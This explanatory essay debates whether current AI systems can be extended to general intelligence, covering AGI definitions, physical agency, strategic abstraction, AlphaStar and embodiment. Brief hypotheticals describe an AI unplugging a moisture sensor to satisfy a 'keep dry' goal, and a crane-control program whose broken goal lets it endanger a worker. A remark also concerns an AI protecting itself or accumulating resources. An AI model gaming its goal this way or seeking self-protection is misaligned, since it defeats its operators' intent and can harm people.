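# Can existing AI systems be extended to general intelligence? Physical action, strategic abstraction and AGI timelines

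## What counts as general intelligence, and what current systems are said to lack

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all tasks in a stated range. Researchers disagree about the range, most of all about whether it should include physical tasks such as cooking a meal. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, one of its co-authors, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work.

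In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the AGI era had begun. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh said he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

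Some critics argue that current AI systems do not act in the physical world or pursue goals there at an abstract level, as a person running a business does. Higher test scores would not answer this objection, and the critics argue that adding parts to these systems would not bring them closer to general intelligence. Other researchers expect added parts to be enough. Still others would make existing systems larger or build a different kind of system.

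### How a general-purpose model works

The systems in dispute are large general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Developers train them on text, images and code, and do not build them for one job. In the first stage of training, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. If the model gave that token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The algorithm works to lower this penalty over an enormous body of text.

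Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar, because the word often depends on facts about the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, went further, telling Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system gains a much broader capacity by mastering it. After training a system on prediction, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn reward, such as writing code that passes its tests. Scaling means improving a system by giving it more parameters, data or computation, in training or in use, without changing its basic design.

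A trained language model only emits tokens, and it acts because other software treats some of them as instructions. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lima, for example, the model might emit text naming a search tool and a query. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then emits either an answer or another tool request. The same loop can run code, press keys, move a mouse pointer or send commands to a robot. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind group these outputs as "action generation" and divide them into motor control, computer control and tool use. Developers also train vision-language-action models (VLAs) to turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements.

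The scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that feeds it information, runs its tools and organises its steps. A component is any separately built part that developers join to a model, such as a memory store, a planner, a vision system or a robot controller. It is often unclear how much of a system's performance comes from the model and how much from what surrounds it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without written instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in a standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that this is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

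### Three kinds of definition

Most researchers define AGI in terms of cognitive tasks only. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by performance and generality. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the level closest to earlier ideas of AGI. A system at this level does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks and can learn new ones. They say physical skill would make a system more general, but they do not require it for AGI. They also allow that a system may need a body to acquire some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks draw on. If so, robots would matter for developing AGI even under a definition that covers only cognitive tasks.

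Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turn the cognitive approach into a score that measures AI systems against a well-educated adult. They base their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. One version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and psychomotor skill, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues drop the six physical or sensory ones. They did this deliberately to measure the mind separately from the quality of its sensors and actuators.

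*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) defends the same boundary by citing Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations nobody would mistake for a lack of general intelligence. These examples are good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require dexterity, but weaker evidence that a system could do without any contact with its surroundings. The paper itself requires some way of interacting with the world, if only through a screen, keyboard and mouse.

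A different choice of weights gives a very different verdict. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) computes generality as

G = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × S

where C is a system's average over several cognitive domains, S is its score for sensory and motor ability, and every domain earns 0, 0.5 or 1. A model with full marks in reasoning and language and no sensory or motor ability would get 0.5. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues a model with no motor ability at all could still reach 100%. No experiment will decide between these numbers, because the disagreement is about what to count.

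Economic definitions set the threshold for AGI by the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so the wording seems to include physical tasks. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant it to, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but this is weak evidence about a text written three years earlier. Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, observes that work becomes less valuable when machines take it over, and people find other work, as they did after leaving the farms. The threshold would then move each time a machine came near it. OpenAI has since grown less attached to the wording. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the company's mission without repeating the charter's definition.

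The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets a more demanding standard. By AGI he means some combination of chips, algorithms and, where useful, remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do. It could start and run a company, carry out research, learn new skills, and handle an unfamiliar robot after a little practice. Morris and colleagues describe two older proposals that would each test part of this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a machine that could work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman would give an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million.

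These differences can change whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on a full psychometric profile or the efficiency of learning new skills. Under the economic definition, it remained undecided for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. The definition also affects any timeline, meaning a forecast of when AGI will exist, which is best given as probabilities over dates.

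### Paper problems and house cats

Two machine-learning researchers, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Yann LeCun, disagreed along the same lines in July 2026. Wilson held that AI had already passed a common-sense standard for AGI on problems one can solve on paper. LeCun pointed to house cats and domestic robots. A cat cannot do algebra, but it can find its way around a cluttered room and cope when someone moves the furniture. A useful household robot would have to do at least as much.

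Both can be right, because Wilson limited his claim to work on paper. His case has also grown stronger since July. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It also notes that OpenAI has proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and credits it to a more capable internal model. Neither result addresses the comparison with a cat, and people still disagree about whether a system that is skilled on paper but not in a kitchen should be called "general".

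LeCun does not accept that human intelligence is general. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that one can speak of cat-level or human-level intelligence but that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, proposes replacing AGI as the goal with a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do. LeCun's cat comparison is therefore best read as a complaint about which abilities current systems lack, whatever the goal is called.

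LeCun wants a different kind of system to supply them. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. A world model is an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Arguments of this sort also often refer to embodiment and grounding. Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. Grounding is a connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for, which a system may gain through data or interaction. A child learns what "slippery" means partly by dropping things, but it is disputed whether a model can learn such meanings from text and pictures.

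### Physical-world agency and strategic abstraction

Critics say current systems lack two separate abilities. One is physical-world agency, the ability to pursue a goal by sensing and changing physical surroundings, correcting course as they respond. For example, a robot folding a towel locates a corner with its camera, grips it and lifts. If the cloth slips, the robot has to notice and grip again. Replaying a fixed sequence of movements would not count as physical-world agency, because the robot would not respond to the slip.

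A robot can have this ability within narrow limits. *Physical AI* (2026) reserves the term "Physical AGI" for a system that acts effectively across tasks, surroundings and bodies, and learns more when it doesn't know enough, without being redesigned for each task. The towel robot would fall far short of this definition. The paper adds that a longer list of tasks or a larger model does not establish such generality.

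Strategic abstraction is the ability to make and revise plans in terms of high-level real-world things, such as rivals, markets, laws and months of work, and to turn those plans into concrete steps. For example, a program planning a product launch would pick a date with a competitor's likely release in mind, allow time for regulatory approval, and divide the months before the launch into tasks for particular people. If the competitor then cut its price, the program would have to work out which parts of the plan still made sense. Writing a plausible launch document is easier, and a system that could do only that would not fully have this ability.

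The examples show that a system can have one ability without the other, since the towel robot doesn't need the concept of a market and the launch program doesn't need hands. Burnell and colleagues make a similar distinction between a system's ability to execute an action and its ability to decide which action to attempt, and they classify planning separately, under executive functions.

A system can play a strategy game well and still lack strategic abstraction. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, managed an economy, scouted a hidden opponent and beat leading human players. Sublime (2024) points out in *The AI Race* that AlphaStar could at first play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it knew. A real market has no fixed set of situations to learn, and its rules can change while firms are competing.

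### The extension argument

With these terms in place, the critics' case takes the following form:

1. General intelligence requires both physical-world agency and strategic abstraction.
2. Current AI systems lack both.
3. No component added to a current system would supply them.
4. Therefore, extending current systems will not produce general intelligence.

Anyone who defines general intelligence as purely cognitive will reject the requirement of physical-world agency. Strategic abstraction is harder to dismiss, because planning counts as cognitive on any of the definitions above, though Hendrycks and colleagues treat planning as only one of five skills within reasoning. The argument does not need both requirements. If general intelligence requires strategic abstraction, and no added part can supply it, then adding parts to existing systems will not produce general intelligence, however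 good robots become.

A critic must also explain why strength elsewhere cannot make up for a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives a reason when he objects to equally weighted scores. Under equal weights, a system with 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories gains nine points towards AGI from speed alone, yet he doubts that a system that retains nothing new between sessions should be called generally intelligent. The same reasoning would apply to a system that had read everything about business but could not keep to a plan for a month.

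The claim that current systems lack both abilities was a fair description of language models when most critics made it. But by November 2026, general-purpose models led robot-control rankings. For physical-world agency, "lack" now has to mean something like "fall well short of a capable human", which is a matter of degree and can be measured.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about components, which is also the hardest to establish because it covers parts that nobody has built yet. Bakshi (2026) makes one of the most similar published arguments in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one does not carry over to the rest. He concludes that neither a single architectural advance nor scaling alone can produce AGI. Even if he is right, the critics need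 a stronger claim, because many advances together might still produce it.

The conclusion, which covers any kind of extension, is also broader than the premises, which cover only added components. A developer can extend a system by scaling it without adding a component. A critic therefore needs a separate reason to think that more training would not produce the missing abilities inside the model.

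The four positions disagree about these steps. Those who say that the abilities cannot be added to existing systems accept all three premises and the conclusion. Those who say that intelligence must be learned from the physical world accept them too, and add that a different kind of system could acquire the missing abilities. Those who would add components to existing systems reject the premise that no component would supply the abilities. Those who would rely on scaling can grant that premise but reject the conclusion, because they expect a larger or longer-trained model to develop the abilities without new components.

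## The view that agency and strategic abstraction cannot be bolted on

Critics who expect added parts to fail usually start from the abilities an agent needs. Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and essayist, argued in two essays, in 2017 and 2023, that nobody understood certain abilities well enough to build them, and that larger versions of existing systems would not produce them by accident. She did not claim to prove that no component could ever work, and she later withdrew part of her argument.

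### Percepts and concepts

*Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (Constantin, 2017) starts from a kind of reasoning that most adults find easy. Someone who knows that all men are mortal can conclude that Socrates is mortal without any data about him. This differs from seeing 999 mortal men and expecting the next one to be mortal too. The deduction needs predicate logic, the part of logic that deals with "for all" and "there exists". To assign a probability to a statement about all men, a system must first determine what counts as a man and how many men there are.

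A system that receives only pictures has no such list. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a set of 4,096 brightness values, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The system may find a cluster of nearby points, most of which are pictures of men. Constantin calls such a cluster a percept. A concept, in her terms, still refers to the same things when the raw data change. If a new camera takes pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, each picture becomes a set of 16,384 numbers. The old cluster contains none of the new pictures, although the men in front of the camera are the same.

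Constantin described neural networks as simplified versions of Bayesian networks, which are explicit models of how probabilities depend on one another. Nobody knew a general way to assign and update probabilities for "for all" statements in a Bayesian network, so she inferred that nobody knew how to do it in a neural network either. Anyone who expected deep learning to reach general intelligence would therefore have to believe that networks would learn to represent objects without their designers understanding how. She doubted this. She thought image recognition had worked because researchers already knew a good deal about vision and had built that knowledge into the networks. She compared hoping to get intelligence from very large networks to hoping to cure cancer by piling up biological data.

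The essay's argument is weakest where it infers the limits of what training can find from the limits of what designers understand. Within two months of the essay, OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that a single unit inside it tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to detect sentiment. This is a counterexample to the idea that people must understand a concept at the level of algorithms before a network can learn it, but a modest one, because knowing the sentiment of a review helps to predict its text. The result did not show that the network could use the concept for any other purpose.

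### What an agent needs

In *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (2023), Constantin argued that an AI able to pursue goals in the world was more than ten years away. She held that an agent needs a model of the world, the ability to reason about the effects of its own actions, and goals that persist when its concepts change.

A system needs a world model to pursue goals that are about the world rather than its sensor readings. If a system with the goal "keep the warehouse dry" could represent only the reading on a moisture sensor, unplugging the sensor would serve its goal as well as keeping the warehouse dry.

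Causal reasoning is necessary because an agent has to predict what will happen if it intervenes, which may differ from what it has usually seen. Suppose a shop sells many umbrellas on days when it displays them by the door, but puts them there only when the forecast is for rain. Write S for high umbrella sales and D for the display. Then

P(S | D) ≠ P(S | do(D))

The left side is the probability of high sales on days when the display happened to be up. The right side is the probability if the shop puts the display up whatever the weather. The first might be 80% and the second 30%, since people were buying umbrellas because of the rain. A program can use the first number to predict sales from past records, but it needs the second to plan what the shop should do.

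Constantin's requirement about goals is the least familiar, and her example of the two cameras helps explain it. A program might have to keep people out of a loading bay while a crane is moving. Its engineers express the goal as a score U, which drops by one each time a picture taken while the crane is moving lands in the "person" cluster. The company then installs the better camera. No new picture can land in the old cluster, so the score never drops, even if the program runs the crane with someone standing beneath it.

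An engineer can repair this with a conversion T that averages each block of four pixels in the new picture x′ into one. The program then uses U(T(x′)), and the goal works again. But the engineer supplied T, and she knew it was the right conversion because she knew what the goal was for.

Higher-level concepts are harder to convert. For example, a firm might tell a planning program to keep its customers, where "customer" means a row in a table of subscribers. If the firm then starts selling through shops, the rows disappear while people go on buying the product. A manager would adapt the goal without much trouble. The program would have to decide whether "customer" now means the people who pay, the people who use the product or the shops that place orders, and the old table doesn't contain the answer. Strategic abstraction constantly involves such changes, because firms merge, laws redefine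 terms and new products make the boundaries of a market less clear.

These requirements also suggest why added parts might not help. A separate planner depends on the model to describe its options. If the model can supply only percepts, the planner will search through percepts, and a separate store of goals will hold goals that go out of date when the percepts change. Each new part would depend on concepts the system lacks. This is probably the best reason to believe that no added component would supply strategic abstraction, but it assumes that the underlying model lacks usable concepts. If a model already has a usable concept of a customer, it can pass that concept to a planner.

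### Chess from pictures

Constantin illustrated the problem with chess. She wrote that an engine trained on one format for representing the game would generally be unable to transfer its knowledge to another. Readers replied that this was easy to fix by connecting the engine to a vision network and having it play from pictures of the board.

They were right that the combination plays. The vision network v turns a picture into a list of pieces and squares, and the engine f turns the list into a move, so the whole system computes

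move = f(v(picture))

Neither part gains any understanding. The engine still receives the same kind of list and would give the same move if a person had typed it in. The vision network can distinguish a bishop from a pawn but has no information about which is worth more. The programmer who wrote the code connecting them knew that the picture and the list describe the same game, which is the knowledge Constantin said the engine lacked.

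Suppose a shadow makes the vision network report a white bishop as a pawn, so that its list of pieces contains nine white pawns. A human player would know that this is impossible, since each side starts with eight pawns and no piece turns into a pawn, and would look at the board again. A system that simply connects the vision network to a chess engine would pass the false list to the engine. A programmer could add a check that rejects impossible positions and triggers another look at the board. This would make the system better at playing chess from pictures, but it would still need a programmer to fix the next unforeseen problem.

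One can fairly object to looking for understanding inside one part, because it may belong to the whole system, just as no single neuron in a person's brain has the goal of winning at chess. But the whole system still has to cope with changes its designers did not prepare for, which a pipeline with a fixed connection between its parts cannot do. A general-purpose model that reads pictures and writes code is better placed, because it could write the conversion itself.

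There is also some evidence that one network can apply what it learned about chess to unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million parameters and found that it consistently chose valid moves in situations very different from those in its training. A network that had only memorised common positions would be unlikely to do this, so this one seems to have learned the rules in a reusable form. However, the tests used unfamiliar positions but kept the same representation of the game, and following the rules requires much less than forming a plan.

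### AlphaStar and strategies selected in training

If a system learns about causes by intervening, video games should be a good place to learn, since a program can easily try millions of actions. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, did this on an enormous scale. The game runs in real time, and each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. A good player scouts by sending a unit to look at the opponent's buildings, then works out what army the opponent will produce and prepares a counter to it.

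DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games. Then it set up a league in which many versions of the program played one another, and reinforcement learning adjusted each version towards whatever won. According to The Register (2019), the training took 44 days on 384 of Google's specialised processing units, which would have cost an outside customer about $3.2 million. Each version in training played 16,000 matches at once, according to a passage in DeepMind's paper highlighted by gwern, a writer on machine learning. He also described as "a nasty hack" DeepMind's decision to give the network a summary of a build order, the sequence in which a player constructs things. The summary was taken from human games, so some of AlphaStar's strategic knowledge came from people.

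*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. DeepMind (2019) stated that AlphaStar played on the official server, with the same maps and conditions as its human opponents.

In *AlphaStar*, orthonormal (2019), a pseudonymous writer who had followed the game for years, called the result less impressive than it sounded. Orthonormal praised DeepMind for getting reinforcement learning to work in so large a game, but argued that the program hardly did the "strategy" part of a strategy game. A human player can reason that if they do X, their opponent could do Y, so they should do something else. In the league, versions that did X lost to versions that did Y, and training replaced the losers with versions that did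 something else. The surviving version might play just as the human would without ever having considered what the opponent could do, and it would have no good answer to a strategy that had not come up in the league.

The replays gave this argument some support. AlphaStar carried out a few strategies extremely well and reacted little to what its opponents were building. When it played the Zerg race it relied on early attacks, so the versions that played the other races had never trained against a Zerg player who prepared for a long game. In one match AlphaStar trapped its new units by surrounding them with its own factories. The game allows players to lift factories out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead and began rebuilding it before the units could leave.

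Other players corrected parts of this account. AlphaStar did scout, and sometimes looked for particular buildings early in a game, though it was much worse at scouting than at fighting. The version that played the match with the trapped units had been saved partway through training. A later version won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, and orthonormal then withdrew a suggestion that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players. Yet in the game it lost, AlphaStar kept building the same units after Serral had changed his army to defeat them. Another player at the same event beat it in seven out of ten games. The evidence suggests that AlphaStar could adapt its strategy, but only weakly.

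AlphaStar's earlier victories are weaker evidence of strategy, because the program had physical advantages over its opponents. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), written for the research group AI Impacts, examined how fast each side had played. In one match AlphaStar averaged fewer actions a minute than MaNa, 180 against 270, but it reached its highest speeds in battle, where every action mattered. MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders.

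Korzekwa compared these figures with 15 recorded matches between professionals. In combat, human players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, measured over five seconds. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in every match it won against MaNa, with perfect accuracy. It also received a list of units and their properties instead of a picture on a screen, and in its ten victories it could see the whole map at once, except for the areas hidden from any player. When DeepMind made a new version move a camera around as people do, MaNa won, although that version had also had less training. The professionals faced a different version of the program in every match, so any change in AlphaStar's strategy from one game to the next came from DeepMind switching versions. Each version had up to 200 years of playing experience.

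DeepMind dealt with most of these complaints before the matches that earned the Grandmaster rank. It limited the program's speed and made it use a camera, and in the games Korzekwa looked at, its speed peaked at 380 actions a minute, outside combat. But AlphaStar still made strategic mistakes, blocking itself into its own base and sticking to failing plans. Korzekwa concluded that either AI can plan over long periods and weigh competing priorities, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities can be done well without them.

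### Christiano's reply

Besides describing AlphaStar's faults, Orthonormal argued that known forms of reinforcement learning could never produce genuine causal reasoning. At best they would produce a system that acted as a reasoner would, after using a great deal of computation to eliminate worse strategies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what "genuine" meant. He replied that causal reasoning looks like another type of computation, and that training could eventually find it because training searches through possible computations by making many small adjustments.

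Christiano's main example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It normally combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a tree search, which works through possible moves and replies. Without the search, the network still plays at a professional level and can handle positions that never occurred in its training. Christiano wanted to know how this differed from the reasoning that AlphaStar was supposed to lack. He thought AlphaStar might be weak mostly because its network was small, with only about 80 million parameters. His best guess was that a network would need between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters to compete with a human.

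Orthonormal answered that AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from a hand-written search algorithm. During training, the search worked through the "if I do this, they will do that" reasoning, and the network learned to imitate its results. Nobody could run the same search in StarCraft II, which has too many possible actions and hides too much from the players. Christiano expected that training could reach a similar level without the search by using perhaps ten times as much compute, and at most a hundred times. Orthonormal still thought that training a system to reason about causes in general would take too much compute without a new architecture.

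By this point Orthonormal and Christiano disagreed mainly about how much training causal reasoning would require. Orthonormal had accepted that training could in principle produce a system that acts like a reasoner. If the system did so in every situation, including new ones, it is hard to see what would be missing. Christiano's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that training can never produce causal reasoning. It is weaker as a forecast, because the training required may be too much to be practical. Only tests on unfamiliar strategic problems can show whether training has produced causal reasoning in the much larger models of 2026.

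Their exchange also includes a counterexample to the view that added parts never bring new abilities. The tree search in AlphaGo Zero is a component that lets the program consider what would happen if it acted differently. This search requires the exact rules of Go, and no one can supply equivalent rules for a market. But in November 2019 DeepMind published MuZero, which learned its own model of each game and used it to search. MuZero matched DeepMind's AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although only AlphaZero had been given the rules. So a search component can work with a learned model, at least where the game is fixed and the score is clear.

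### Learning that has to be there from the start

Peter Voss, who runs an AI company, and the computer scientist Mlađan Jovanović reject extension for a different reason. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, they contrast a system that has knowledge with one that can acquire it. A language model gets almost all its knowledge in training, before anyone uses it. If its developers later train it on something new, it may lose some of its earlier knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They argue that a general intelligence must learn continuously from experience, form new concepts by itself, and monitor and direct its own thinking.

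They want these abilities in one integrated design. Suppose a bookkeeper discovers that one supplier's "refunds" are really discounts on future orders. A memory store could keep a note of this for a language model to look up, but the bookkeeper also gains a new category. She will notice the same practice in other suppliers' accounts and reread old invoices with it in mind. If learning a concept changes how a system interprets everything else, that learning is hard to confine to a separate module. Voss and Jovanović also criticize most earlier cognitive architectures, which are designs that try to include all the structures a mind needs, as far too modular.

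Part of Voss and Jovanović's case still seems sound, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. But their 2023 claim that language models fundamentally lack robust reasoning because they work by correlation is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results in advanced mathematics. They also predicted that early versions of a true AGI would do very badly on existing benchmarks. That may be true, but it makes their preferred approach hard to test against its rivals, and Voss's company has a commercial interest in that approach. Even if continuous learning is essential, developers might be able to add it later by finding a way to update an existing model safely while people are using it. Voss and Jovanović show only that this problem was unsolved in 2023.

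A 2025 post on the blog The Deep Dish states the view most bluntly. Its author lists the usual extensions to language models, such as longer inputs, prompts the model writes for itself and an added reinforcement-learning module, and denies that any of them brings AGI closer. Unlike Constantin in 2017, he accepts that these models have learned something about causes and how the world works, but he thinks they have nothing to lose. An amoeba acts because it must keep its internal chemistry within certain limits or die, whereas a language model has no such limits and its mistakes do not threaten its existence.

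This may explain why living things began to act, but it is a poor argument against adding agency as a component. An engineer can give a robot a battery level to protect and a temperature to stay below, and both would be added parts. If the objection is that the robot would not really care about its battery, it concerns feelings or consciousness, and a system might plan a product launch competently without either. The Deep Dish is stronger on creativity, where it quotes Constantin's 2023 essay on what happens when someone is trying to fix a device. The person tries the standard tricks without success, then stops, looks at the device differently and sees which part is in the way. AlphaStar showed no sign of such a moment when it tore down a factory and began to rebuild it.

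### What Constantin took back

In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin explained that her 2023 essay had rested mostly on doubt that machine-learning models were on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, or even what makes animal intelligence good enough for survival. She no longer had that doubt, and would now bet that the industry would sooner or later create minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are".

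Her reasons concerned money and people more than neural networks. She had expected no one to invest heavily in AI-trained robots, because training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and conventional industrial robots were cheaper. Then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million, and another, Skild, reportedly raised close to $300 million. She had also wrongly assumed that researchers with unusual ideas about AGI would struggle to find funding. If existing methods were missing something, someone would probably get funding to look for it.

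Constantin's change of mind is evidence against the view that AGI is out of reach, but it does little to weaken the view that adding parts to existing systems will not produce it. She did not report finding that networks form concepts in her sense, or that their goals survive a change of concepts. She had come to expect that the industry would pay for a conceptual breakthrough, so someone could agree with everything in the new essay and still believe that AGI needs one.

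She kept two of her doubts. She still believed there was something special about agency, or goal-seeking, which humans and other mammals clearly have and the AI models of the time did not. It might include awareness of one's own existence, which she thought an AI would need before it could reliably protect itself or accumulate resources. She admitted she did not fully understand what this special quality was, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that a newer model had it.

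She also thought that no system could master the physical world without interacting with it. In her view, papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much of what an experimenter or a hardware engineer has to know, so an AI trained only on digital data would not invent things that worked at the first attempt. She was willing to bet that no version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would replace laboratory experiments in biotechnology. In particular, she did not believe that any drug would reach clinical trials unless someone had tested it in the laboratory, outside a living body, before trying it on animals.

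## The view that intelligence must be learned from the physical world, by a different kind of system

Other critics share Constantin's view that a system must interact with the physical world to master it, and have built a research programme on that idea. They propose replacing language models with a machine that learns how the world works by watching it and acting in it, as a child does.

Supporters of this view make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that general intelligence requires a body. The second is that it requires some contact with a world outside the system's own symbols, though that world need not be physical. The third and most modest is that a system without physical experience could learn the same things but would need much more data or computing power. If only the third claim is true, robots may offer the most efficient route to AGI, but other routes remain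 possible.

Researchers also define "embodiment" differently. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on its surroundings. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as presence in the physical world. Some of their disagreement is therefore about words, but they differ in substance over a program that has no body even in simulation and works only with files and web pages.

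### The case for a body

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue against the idea that language models alone could lead to AGI. They argue that a sentence gives only one interpretation of a situation and leaves most of it out. The truth of "Pork belly can be eaten" depends on whether the meat is cooked and clean, and whether the eater's religion and health allow it. A list of every exception would be too long to use. Whether someone can eat a particular banana may depend on who owns it, whether it is made of wax and whether the meal has started. Even an answer about ripeness relies on other people having safely eaten bananas of a similar shade.

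The banana example shows that someone needed a body to produce the knowledge, but not that the learner needs one too. A person allergic to bananas can learn from others when a banana is ripe. The argument better shows how much a system would miss if it learned only from text.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that abstract planning requires physical knowledge. A planner cannot choose a feasible route without knowing how much headroom there is and how much weight the floor will bear, and a route that works for a child-sized robot may not work for one the size of a truck. Business plans require physical knowledge too, since a product launch will fail if the plan doesn't account for how long it takes to unload a ship. But a manager can look up unloading times without having worked in a port.

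Finally, they believe most discerning researchers would not accept an AI system as AGI until it had run a robot successfully for a long period in uncontrolled surroundings. That may be a good prediction, but a system can have an ability without having demonstrated it, even if a demonstration would be the most convincing evidence.

In a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees has a clear evolutionary continuity with that of humans. This is weak evidence that a body is necessary, because every agreed example is also made of living cells, and few researchers conclude that a general intelligence must be too.

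Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who contributed a statement to the same report, would drop the term AGI and separate two goals. The first is software that people can ask anything and that does a great deal of economically valuable work, which he thinks today's methods are leading to. The second is human-like AI, which he thinks needs continual learning, the ability to simulate outcomes internally and some form of embodiment. He predicts that the earliest human-like systems will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be language models.

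In *An Eye for an 'I'*, a thesis in logic, Miller (2025) argues that an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world it inhabits, so an agent confined to a simple game can have only limited agency. One of her examples is a program that learned the video game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball. When researchers moved the paddle slightly up the screen, the program struggled, while people adapted quickly. Miller suggests that the people were still making familiar hand and eye movements, whereas for the program the change was like controlling one's hand from a metre away. However, the program had learned only one game, so its difficulty may be due more to narrow training than to the lack of a body.

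Infants first learn where things are and what happens when they let go of them, and later attach words to this knowledge. Developers of vision-language-action models often work in the opposite order, starting with a trained language model and adding images and movements. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that knowledge gained by acting supports language, planning and reasoning in humans.

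Brains seem to reuse their navigation system for tasks other than navigation. In rats, "place cells" fire when the animal is at a particular location, and "grid cells" fire at points that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Researchers taught rats to hold down a lever while a sound changed pitch and to let go at a target pitch. Some of the same cells fired at particular pitches, as if the rat were moving along a line. Other researchers taught people how competent and popular some fictional characters were. When the people later drew inferences about these characters, brain scans showed activity compatible with a grid whose axes were competence and popularity.

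If this is right, people may think about rivals and rank with circuits that evolved for moving around. Strategic abstraction would then grow out of physical agency, so the two abilities that critics say are missing would have a common origin. But the evidence is about how these abilities evolved, and a machine might learn to represent rivals another way. Pezzulo and colleagues also note that grid-cell activity can precede an animal's first experience of navigation, so animals apparently inherit part of their map-making system and adjust it through experience.

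### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence requires grounding but deny that it requires a body. They collect five established definitions of intelligence and argue that a system would satisfy all of them if it had motivation and could predict, understand causes, and learn from experience. They then ask whether each of these requires a body.

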